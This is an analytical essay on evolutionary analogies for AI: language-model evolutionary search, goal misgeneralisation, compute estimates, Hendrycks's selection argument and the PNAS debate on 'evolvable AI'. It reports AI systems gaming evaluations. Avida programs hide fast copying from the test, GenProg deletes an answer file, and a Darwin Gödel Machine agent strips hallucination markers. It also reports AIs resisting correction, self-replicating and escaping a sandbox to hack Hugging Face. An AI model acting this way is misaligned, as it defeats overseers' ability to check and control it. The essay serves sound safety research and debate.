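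The system resembled a scientific community more closely than a population of bacteria. Lo and Zhao think it resembles evolution because it generated variants, kept the promising ones and passed on useful information to later attempts, but a large mathematics department does all of this too. An agent could also combine findings from many others, so an attempt could have more than two parents. Hull's account of theories as lineages would fit the system about as well as it fits human science, and would have the same trouble explaining how an agent combined what it had read.

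The way the agents judged partial results also suggests research rather than blind search. AlphaEvolve can measure whether one arrangement of circles is slightly better than another. An unfinished proof has no such score, and the agents wrote the proof in Lean only after they had found it. So for 88 hours they most likely relied on their own understanding of the mathematics to identify promising results. They could also draw on decades of published work on these equations when choosing what to try.

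The search may still have involved a lot of trial and error. With 10,000 agents, most lines of work presumably led nowhere, and selection among them may have been essential. A full record of the search could show how much trial and error there was. If a few agents divided the problem into steps and assigned them to others, the search was mostly planned research. If thousands of agents tried variations of one another's arguments without being able to tell which would succeed, it was much closer to Campbell's theory. OpenAI's system was coordinated, which suggests at least some planning.

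### What remains of blind variation

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can propose different edits in reply to the same prompt. The edits still aren't blind, because what the model has learned makes them more likely to succeed. Without that advantage, language models would have as much trouble with long programs as random mutation does.

Some of the success might come from recalling known answers, which would involve no search. Researchers who use these systems to find scientific equations have tried to prevent this by adding artificial terms to known formulas. *EvoMO-SR* (Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues, 2026) tested an evolutionary system with a fairly small language model on 129 such problems. The model's knowledge helped it make useful guesses about formulas it could not have memorised, and the system generally predicted the data more accurately than earlier methods.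 But neither the system nor the other methods often recovered the true equation.

People also contribute knowledge when they set up the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. This takes so long because, as with the quantum codes, a score that leaves out one essential property can lead an efficient search to worthless answers.

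The search remains blind to the extent that neither the model nor its users can predict which edits will work. In the search for quantum codes, about 30 percent of the edited programs failed the first quick test, though the model presumably proposed each one as an improvement. Nobody could have predicted which changes to an optimiser would lead to a multiplication method with 48 steps. Researchers could measure this blindness by asking a model to predict each edit's score before the evaluator runs it, which would be far easier than asking an artist to predict the success of every sketch.

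The model learned from human work. A universal Darwinist can reply that some of this work came from centuries of trial and error, but the training data also contain a great deal that people calculated or derived. As with Campbell's shortcuts, tracing the knowledge back to its origins supports only the moderate view of universal Darwinism.

Yudkowsky's measure of selection in bits gives a rough idea of how much selection contributes compared with the language model. ShinkaEvolve tested 150 programs to beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing. If each score only decided whether to keep a program, selection supplied at most 150 bits, while even a page of code takes thousands of bits to specify. This isn't a strict limit, because the prompts also included the scores, which could convey more than a decision to keep or reject. But most of the information in the winning program must have come from the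 language model and the people whose code it learned from.

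## Human evolution as a forecast of how AI will turn out

A person can reject every form of universal Darwinism and still treat human evolution as a precedent for AI. Until recently, natural selection was the only process that had produced a general intelligence, so its results might indicate what to expect from another powerful search. Writers have drawn two main forecasts from it. The first is that AI systems will have goals their designers didn't choose, because natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people want many other things. The second is that AI developers might need about as much computation as evolution needed to produce the human brain.

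### Why people don't want what evolution selected for

Biologists often measure evolutionary success by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the gene copies an individual passes on through its own offspring and those it helps relatives pass on. In the 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection didn't produce people who care only about this. Such people would eat only because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and they would have no use for contraception. He thinks such a mind is possible in principle.

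He answers that brains were learning from rewards long before any of them could reason about reproduction. An animal that eats sugary fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. It can't foresee any of this, so natural selection favoured brains that find sugar rewarding. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the food, sex and status they already enjoyed. Replacing all these rewards with the single explicit goal of maximising fitness would have taken many coordinated changes, which evolution is bad at making. The goal would also have been useless to them, because nobody had a concept of natural selection until the nineteenth century, and someone who tried to maximise fitness without knowing what causes it would have done badly.

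Many people now understand evolutionary fitness, but hardly any of them adopt it as their goal. So a mind can know what a process selected it for without caring about it.

### The same argument about AI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made evolution central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *IABIED Book Review* (Stephen McAleese, 2026) summarizes their argument. The book describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted", because gradient descent adjusts a network until it scores well without anyone designing its goals. In one of the book's stories, two aliens predict what humans will want. The first expects humans to care only about reproducing. The second correctly expects them to have a collection of drives that used to lead to reproduction, and to enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

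The book then imagines a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to delight users so that they keep paying. Many different inner goals could produce delightful conversation during training. Once Mink is powerful enough to have other options, it might satisfy its real goal best with meaningless strings of text, much as sucralose satisfies a taste for sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have alien goals and kill everyone.

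In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates two claims. The first is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things, which he hopes is uncontroversial. The second is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Even if both are true, they don't show that training will give an AI goals of that kind, and *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes the book for barely justifying this step.

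McAleese describes an experiment that would have helped the book, though the book doesn't seem to mention it. Researchers trained a program to play a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the program still ran to the end and usually missed it. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward during training, so there was no difference in score to favour the intended goal. Training may also favour whichever goal is simpler.

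Putting the coin in random places during training helps, but the researchers must first realise which goals the program might confuse. McAleese adds that a capable AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, just as most people would refuse a treatment that made them care only about reproductive fitness.

### What natural selection could not reach

*I enjoyed most of IABIED* praises the book's account of evolution but finds that it leaves most of the better-informed counterarguments unanswered. The AI researcher Quintin Pope made the main one two years earlier in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that natural selection can change only the genome, which influences how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, so it can't directly change what a person learns. Gradient descent directly adjusts a neural network's connections.

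Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, compares how much the genome and the brain can store in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, whereas the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. Even if each synapse stores very little, the genome is too small to specify most of what an adult knows.

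Pope also rejects the idea that our ancestors' environment was the training and the modern world is the test. A child born today starts learning afresh, and if it comes to love ice cream, it learns this from eating ice cream. In machine learning terms, an ancestral human and a modern one are two training runs on different data, so different results would not be surprising. Pope thinks AI training is better compared to the way a person's values develop from rewards during their lifetime.

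This seriously weakens the forecast. Natural selection had to influence what a person would want after twenty years of learning, and it could do so only through a limited number of genes. Its failure to instil an abstract goal is poor evidence about gradient descent, which can alter every connection in a network. But that control doesn't help when the right and wrong goals earn the same score. Gradient descent could alter every connection in the CoinRun program, which still learned the wrong goal.

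Pope's preferred comparison isn't entirely reassuring either, because people don't simply come to want whatever would reward them. Byrnes remarks in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that he has no wish to take cocaine, so a designer who had relied on reward to predict his goals would have been wrong.

### Whether language models restore the two levels

Pope says that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build into the system a learner whose measure of success ignored human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that shaped it, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. Some readers think developers have since begun to do something similar.

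McAleese points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well with that reward model, as an animal learns from rewards that its genome has already fixed. This process has two levels, but the second stage still adjusts the chatbot's parameters directly. Developers can also read its answers, collect new comparisons and train it again within days. Unlike a baby, the chatbot has already learned a great deal about human values from text.

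Long chains of reasoning are a closer match. A model may write tens of thousands of words before answering a hard question. In this comparison, training sets the parameters as evolution sets the genome, and the chain of reasoning corresponds to what a person works out in a lifetime. The model then starts the next question without that chain. If training rewards only the final answer, the model might pursue all sorts of aims while reasoning.

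However, methods such as GRPO change the probability of every word in a chain of thought according to how good the answer was. An animal's thoughts have no comparable effect on its genes. The imbalance is also much smaller than the one between learning within a lifetime and natural selection. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. A chain of 100,000 words has about a ten-thousandth as many steps, and the model begins it with everything it learned in training.

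Long reasoning therefore brings back part of the structure that Pope thought developers would avoid. The comparison is stronger for AI systems that keep notes and work for days between corrections, because their own earlier work guides more of what they do.

### Whether people abandoned evolution's goal

Some writers draw the opposite lesson from the same history. According to Byrnes's summary of the debate, Kaj Sotala argues that natural selection favours particular traits, that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them, and that people have kept the drives selection gave them. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace also think human goals have survived modern life fairly well.

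The traits that selection favours can change completely. When soot darkened the trees in nineteenth-century England, dark peppered moths did better than pale ones, and when the air became cleaner, pale moths did better again. Selection favoured no single trait throughout, so it would be odd to expect the moths' descendants to have learned one as a goal. An AI developer, however, can reward the same behaviour throughout training. On this view, training an AI to care about people resembles selecting parents to care about their children, which most parents still do.

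Contraception is also a less dramatic break than it seems. Foraging peoples limited the size of their families long before the pill, sometimes by killing newborns or leaving them to die. Sex alone was never enough to produce surviving descendants, because people also needed a separate desire to look after children. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that selection spreads traits, not molecules of DNA, since an animal would gain nothing by putting extra copies of its genome in every cell. Most people do want there to be more people like themselves. The post also suggests, though nobody can test it, that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today by distracting our ancestors from everything else that led to industrial civilisation.

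Pessimists can point out that women in most countries now have fewer than the about 2.1 children each needed to keep the population stable, and that men do not spend their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. They can also accept that people have kept their old drives, because they worry that an AI will keep the drives it got in training and that these will have different effects once it has more options.

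The two sides largely agree about human beings but disagree about what to call the training target. The result held up well if the target was caring for children, but not if it was fitness. For an AI, the equivalent question is what its training rewards. A chatbot trained on people's ratings has learned to produce answers that raters like, which may be honest or merely convincing.

Byrnes tries to avoid the dispute by replacing evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. Ev writes the brain's learning algorithm, chooses its rewards, tests some humans in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and leaves them alone until today. Ev chose a taste for sweetness with fruit in mind and a taste for novelty to make people explore. Despite having designed every reward, Ev would be surprised to return and find ice cream, video games, and people taking Ozempic because they dislike the appetite they were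 given.

Pope's objection applies less to this version, because Ev stands for a programmer and a human lifetime stands for training. It depends, however, on Ev being absent, whereas developers can watch an AI and intervene. Byrnes accepts that this difference is important, but he doubts that developers will keep up with systems that discover new things for themselves.

### Sudden gains in ability

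Soares also used human history to predict what he called the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will extend far beyond anything it was trained on, but its good behaviour will not. Humans similarly reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

Pope's explanation for the human case doesn't carry over to AI. In other animals, nearly everything an individual learns dies with it. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, keeping even a tiny fraction of it made an enormous difference. If one in 10,000 of those 1.2 billion updates reaches the next generation, that is 120,000 updates for every step of natural selection.

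AI developers have no such neglected resource. They put most of their computation into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small learners that they then delete. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Pope thinks progress could still become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own data, but he regards these as new mechanisms that researchers can study directly.

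Quintin Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases. Pope replied in the comments that Mowshowitz had misunderstood him and that he was rejecting two particular ways of arguing from evolution. His original wording was broader than that, and Mowshowitz was right to challenge it, because knowing why something happened once helps us judge where it might happen again.

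Byrnes argues more specifically that Pope discusses only how people passed ideas on, while human knowledge grew because people could also generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense. In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models could not yet do all of this to any significant degree.

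The OpenAI agents that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem must have had some of this judgement, at least in mathematics. That supports Byrnes's view of what matters for ability, but it isn't evidence about whether good behaviour will fail to keep pace, which was the alarming half of the prediction.

### The cost of repeating evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it might take to build an AI that could transform the economy. One of her estimates covered everything that nervous systems had computed since they first appeared, about a billion years ago. Most animals in that time were tiny, so she used figures suited to something like a nematode worm. With 10²¹ animals alive at any moment, each performing 10⁴ operations a second for 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

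10²¹ × 10⁴ × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁴¹ operations

Cotra's central figure was about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave this estimate a weight of only 10 percent and treated it as close to an upper limit, since a developer with that much computation might simply search as evolution had. Another of her estimates started from a single human life, in which a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years performs about 10²⁴ in total. Combining all her estimates, she thought transformative AI was about as likely to arrive before 2050 as after.

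The evolutionary figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals lived, and there is no way to know how lucky evolution was. Yudkowsky also objected in 2021 that AI developers would find some other method, so they would learn very little from the amount of computation evolution used.

Byrnes had already explained why programmers would design learning algorithms themselves rather than use automated search. Engineers studied how birds' wings work and then designed aircraft, and people wrote every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks automated search is best for programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm is fairly simple to write but takes a great deal of computation to run. If each candidate needed a month to learn about the world before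 anyone could score it, a search that tried them one after another would get twelve results a year. Programmers would look at what had gone wrong and fix it instead of waiting.

Byrnes therefore compares evolution to the programmers, the genome to the code they write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run.

Progress since then has supported his view of how much computation would be needed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The estimate for evolution is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 figure. Models trained with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation now do research mathematics, so the evolution estimate was a very poor guide to what such abilities would require, though it still holds as an upper limit. Cotra's estimate from a single human lifetime was far closer.

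The comparison gives the developers somewhat too much credit, because language models learn from text written by people, whose brains and culture had already taken a billion years to produce. The developers could start from the results of that process instead of repeating it.

Byrnes accepted that the comparison with evolution might hold if gradient descent produced a model that both contained a great deal of knowledge and could keep learning by itself, using methods nobody had designed. He doubted that training would achieve both, because a model that already contains the knowledge in a textbook gains less from learning how to study one. He was right that people would write the learning algorithm, but the resulting models can learn on their own more than he expected. While their parameters stay fixed, current models can pick up a new task from a few examples, or work on a problem for hours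 and build on their own notes.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on evolution

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts one conclusion from the human case, that a process can select by some criterion and produce a mind with a different goal. One example is enough to establish that this can happen, but not how often it happens or how far the goals will differ. The forecast of extinction depends on knowing both.

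A commenter on the post restates the worry without mentioning evolution, arguing that low training error doesn't show how a network achieves it, or therefore what the network will do in new conditions. This is a better argument, and CoinRun supports it better than contraception does because the CoinRun program learned by the same general method as modern AI.

The post compares evolutionary forecasts to estimating the casualties in a current war from the average for past wars. The average may be useful before the war starts, but after that, reports from the front are better evidence. For AI, the current evidence is mixed. Language models usually behave helpfully, and their moral judgements are mostly sensible. McAleese finds this evidence compelling but notes that it concerns today's models, while Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about much more capable ones. An AI can also describe human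 values accurately without sharing them, just as people can understand evolutionary fitness without making it their goal.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* offers an alternative for readers who still want a biological comparison. Breeders, like developers, have a result in mind and can change what they select for when they dislike what they get. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness, and within a few decades many of them sought out human company. Breeding can evidently change what an animal wants in roughly the intended direction. But Belyaev's team judged young foxes partly by how they reacted to a person offering food, so a fox friendly only towards people with food would have passed that part of the test.

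## Whether AI systems themselves undergo natural selection

AI developers decide which models to build on and release, much as Belyaev decided which foxes would breed. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) argues that developers will gradually lose this control because of competition. Natural selection would then shape AI systems and make the most influential ones selfish, even if nobody designed them that way.

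"Selfish" here describes behaviour, not motives. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so a gene for sparing the cubs would not last long. An AI is selfish in this sense if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks first argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, designs and training data, and because systems can imitate one another. Anyone can also copy software perfectly, whereas companies are hard to replicate. Finally, some systems will spread more than others. For example, Google's Chrome browser attracted users with tabs and pop-up blockers while Internet Explorer lost users, and Microsoft eventually built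 its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

The second step is that selection will favour selfish traits. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. An AI deeply embedded in a company's operations is also more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. One careful developer can't prevent this if less careful ones win the market. It could also happen quickly, since a generation of software may last only minutes.

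The second step is much weaker than the first, because Lewontin's conditions imply that traits which help a system spread will become more common, but don't specify which traits those are. Chrome, for example, spread because people liked using it. An AI that breaks the law has more options, but it can also bankrupt its owner. Hendrycks accepts that accuracy and efficiency will also help AI systems spread, so the prediction depends on how often harmful traits help a system spread.

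### Why dogs are not selfish

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, including how accurately things are copied, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but don't mutate, so they are marginal cases.

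AI development is a marginal case for other reasons. Developers borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and they often redesign a system instead of altering it slightly. Most importantly, they have some idea of what a change will do, and they choose which systems to keep. The more foresight directs variation and selection, the less Darwinian the process is. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of what to keep matters most, because a breeder can get the desired result even from random mutations.

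Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs, which vary, inherit their parents' temperament, and differ in how many puppies they have. But people have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument, which starts with a definition that covers dog breeding and ends with a prediction that holds only for blind selection. This criticism succeeds because the difference between natural and artificial selection greatly affects what evolves, even though Hendrycks sets it aside as having little theoretical importance in biology.

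In their sense, a domesticated animal is one whose reproduction people control, whether or not it is safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Competition might still force developers to breed systems they would rather not have. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial pressure, because customers, regulators and courts punished failures. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed poor security and helped to bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has more uses than these technologies, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand its workings less well. AI failures can also be less visible than plane crashes, because a user may never discover that an answer was wrong.

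Boudry and Friederich also concede one case to Hendrycks. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing time, selection could well produce systems that sought power and resisted being switched off. They call this "going feral", by analogy with domestic animals that escape and breed on their own.

### A market that selected for wrong answers

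Selection can also produce a trait that nobody chose, even when people set the rules. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All the agents used one language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task.

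Every answer earned 100 units of currency, whether it was right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers were free, but each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote cost 1 unit, so it broke even at 100 tokens. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, with a prompt that a language model had rewritten from one of the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, a third version removed two agents at random each round and chose parents at random. These are the averages over ten runs of each:

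| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The model gets more answers right when it writes out its working, which takes tokens. Charging for tokens therefore favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and accuracy collapsed. No agent planned this, since neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid, and the agents had no memory.

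The last row suggests that rewriting alone improved accuracy, perhaps because the model tends to add detail, but with only ten runs the rise could be chance. If the rise is real, the transmission term in the Price equation was positive, and part of the improvement in the first market would have happened without selection. In the second market, selection outweighed this effect.

This result makes the comparison with domestication less reassuring, because people controlled every rule and still got useless agents. But the agents were useless because people paid for wrong answers, much as the search for quantum codes went wrong when its score left out distance. A customer who checked the answers would have stopped paying. The agents did not become power-seeking or hard to switch off, so the experiment supports only part of Hendrycks's prediction.

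### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. People set the criteria and control reproduction in a "breeder" scenario, but lose control in an "ecosystem" scenario, where selection arises from an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

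One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote a short program that copied itself in a computer's memory, let copying errors occur, and set no goal. The programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved that had lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites, though none of the programs was remotely intelligent.

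Avida, a later system of self-copying programs, mixes the two scenarios, because people give extra processing time to programs that complete logic tasks. Its co-creator Charles Ofria once tried to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant separately and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs soon evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it, while still copying quickly outside it. This shows that programs can evolve to deceive a breeder without understanding anything.

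*Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, 2026) describes a simulation in which self-copying arose spontaneously among programs that also had problems to solve. The copying and the problem-solving affected each other.

Programs don't have to copy themselves for evolution to produce an unwelcome result, however. *The artificial life lesson*, a post on the blog adaptivesoftware, contrasts Tierra with GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software and scores them with tests that people write. One test compared a program's output with a file containing the right answer. GenProg evolved a program that deleted the file, after which every program got a perfect score.

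The April paper objects to the comparison with domestic animals mainly because breeders selected for traits such as milk or grain yield, which didn't make the animals and plants harder to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, and people control other species through superior intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that danger doesn't require great intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts. Imperfect controls could also increase the danger by favouring AI systems that evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The three researchers therefore want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

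Some writers expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on what it learns and deliberately improve itself. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire resistance genes from unrelated species. A language model could work out what it needs to survive, then find code that provides it.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry answered first in a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, in May 2026, and then in a shorter PNAS commentary in July. Boudry's longest version is *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, named after the sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom multiplies when he chops it up.

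Boudry points out that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can affect only the board, whereas an AI agent may be able to run code and send messages.

The April paper also argued that when anyone can download and modify a model, the situation is more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers and dog owners produced the traditional crops and breeds, and that someone who selects an AI for fraud is still a breeder, though a bad one. He adds that even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the April paper treats as a step towards an ecosystem, agents reproduce according to their results on tests that people chose.

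Boudry says that language models produce deceptive text mainly because they imitate human writing, and that developers train it out when they find it. But if some deceptive behaviour passes the tests and carries over into later models, the developers are in Ofria's position.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They admit that this isn't yet evolution, but think it could lead to evolution. They say governments should act before there is scientific certainty because so much is at stake.

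In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits. He also objects that precaution can also do harm. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. His main argument is that a moth's deceptive wing pattern evolved because moths that had it left more descendants, whereas a deployed language model gains no descendants by deceiving anyone. This is a good reason not to assume that models deceive for their own benefit. It is less convincing as a claim about models in general, because developers keep and build on the ones that make a good impression.

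Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and expects some to escape eventually anyway. He predicts a long arms race like the one with computer viruses, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He recognises one exception, that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but thinks tame AI systems would help people fight feral ones. A commenter on Boudry's essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Escaped AI systems might likewise keep much of their training, at least at first.

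### How fast three kinds of evolution adapt

Lo and Zhao published a mathematical model in November 2026 that quantifies the April paper's claim about speed. It compares Darwinian evolution with two faster kinds. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, such as a wet or a dry year. Each individual prepares for one state, and only those that prepared for the right one have offspring.

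Let p be the probability of a wet year and f the share of a lineage that prepares for one. If everyone prepares for wet years, the lineage dies out in the first dry one. Long-run growth is highest when f equals p. For any other f, the average loss in the logarithm of growth per generation is

lost growth = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose wet years had a probability of 40 percent, and the climate changes so that they have a probability of 60 percent. A lineage that keeps f at 0.4 now loses 0.081, so it typically grows about 8 percent less per generation than one with f at 0.6. In the model's main example, one individual in 10,000 already has the better behaviour. The rest of the population can catch up in three ways:

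- In Darwinian evolution, nobody changes, but the better-adapted lineage gradually takes over.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn. Each generation closes 10 percent of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best one, and passes the improvement on.
- In agent-directed evolution, each generation first tries one or more variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. It keeps the best variant and then learns as before.

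Reducing the lost growth to 1 percent of its initial value takes about 145 generations with Darwinian evolution, 22 with Lamarckian, and 6.2 with agent-directed evolution, or 3.9 if each generation tries ten variants. Darwinian evolution is slow mostly because the better lineage starts out rare. With an advantage of 0.081, it needs roughly ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114, generations to become as common as the other lineage.

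Here, this ranking of long-run speeds holds only if learning closes more than 7.8 percent of the gap per generation. Slower learning would eventually leave the Lamarckian population behind the Darwinian one, because it makes the two lineages more alike and so weakens selection between them.

The model also assumes that learning and every variant move behaviour in the right direction. Agents that search do all the learning that the Lamarckian population does, and more, so they are bound to be faster. The figures show how much foresight would help, but not whether AI systems have it.

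Lo and Zhao then consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong value of f. If the best f is 0.6 but the evaluator rewards 0.7, the searching lineage settles at 0.7 and keeps losing 0.023 per generation. If the evaluator rewards 0.3, the loss rises to 0.19, more than twice what it was before the lineage began to adapt. Trying more variants only makes the lineage reach the wrong value sooner, while its measured score improves as fast as it would with the right target. Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect made-up reports of tool use.

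Natural selection eventually corrects the error in the model, because the lineage that stayed at 0.6 outgrows the other. With a target of 0.7 and the same rare starting lineage, the two would take roughly 400 generations just to reach equal numbers. Hendrycks treats selection as the danger, but it is a safeguard in this model because Lo and Zhao define the right behaviour as the one that makes a lineage grow fastest. If the AI that spreads fastest is one that flatters its users, selection will favour flattery.

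### What the word "Darwinian" leaves open

Participants in this dispute largely agree that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But lions and lapdogs both meet those conditions and behave very differently, so knowing that AI is Darwinian in this minimal sense is almost no help in predicting how it will behave.

Some biologists would define natural selection even more broadly. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population whose members never reproduce can still evolve by natural selection. Hendrycks likewise requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones. Such definitions cover more cases, but they make it harder to draw conclusions about AI from the evolution of animals, which do reproduce.

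Godfrey-Smith's degrees are more informative, but they don't measure danger. Tierra is close to a pure case of Darwinian evolution, but it is harmless on an isolated computer. An AI that deliberately redesigned itself would be much less Darwinian and could be much more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich treat that kind of foresight as a reason to doubt the evolutionary argument, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat it as a reason to worry more. Both can be right, because whether blind selection would shape AI is a separate question from whether people could control it.

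*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS (Rana and Singh, 2026), suggests more specific questions for regulators. They should ask whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, what produces those changes, what favours some changes over others, and what the system can reach outside its own computer. Developers would keep records of how the prompts, memory and code each descended from earlier versions.

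These questions help clarify cases that the word "feral" makes unclear. Commenters on Boudry's second essay pointed to an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That is a serious security failure, and it would become an evolutionary problem if the agents left altered copies of themselves running elsewhere and some copies spread more than others.
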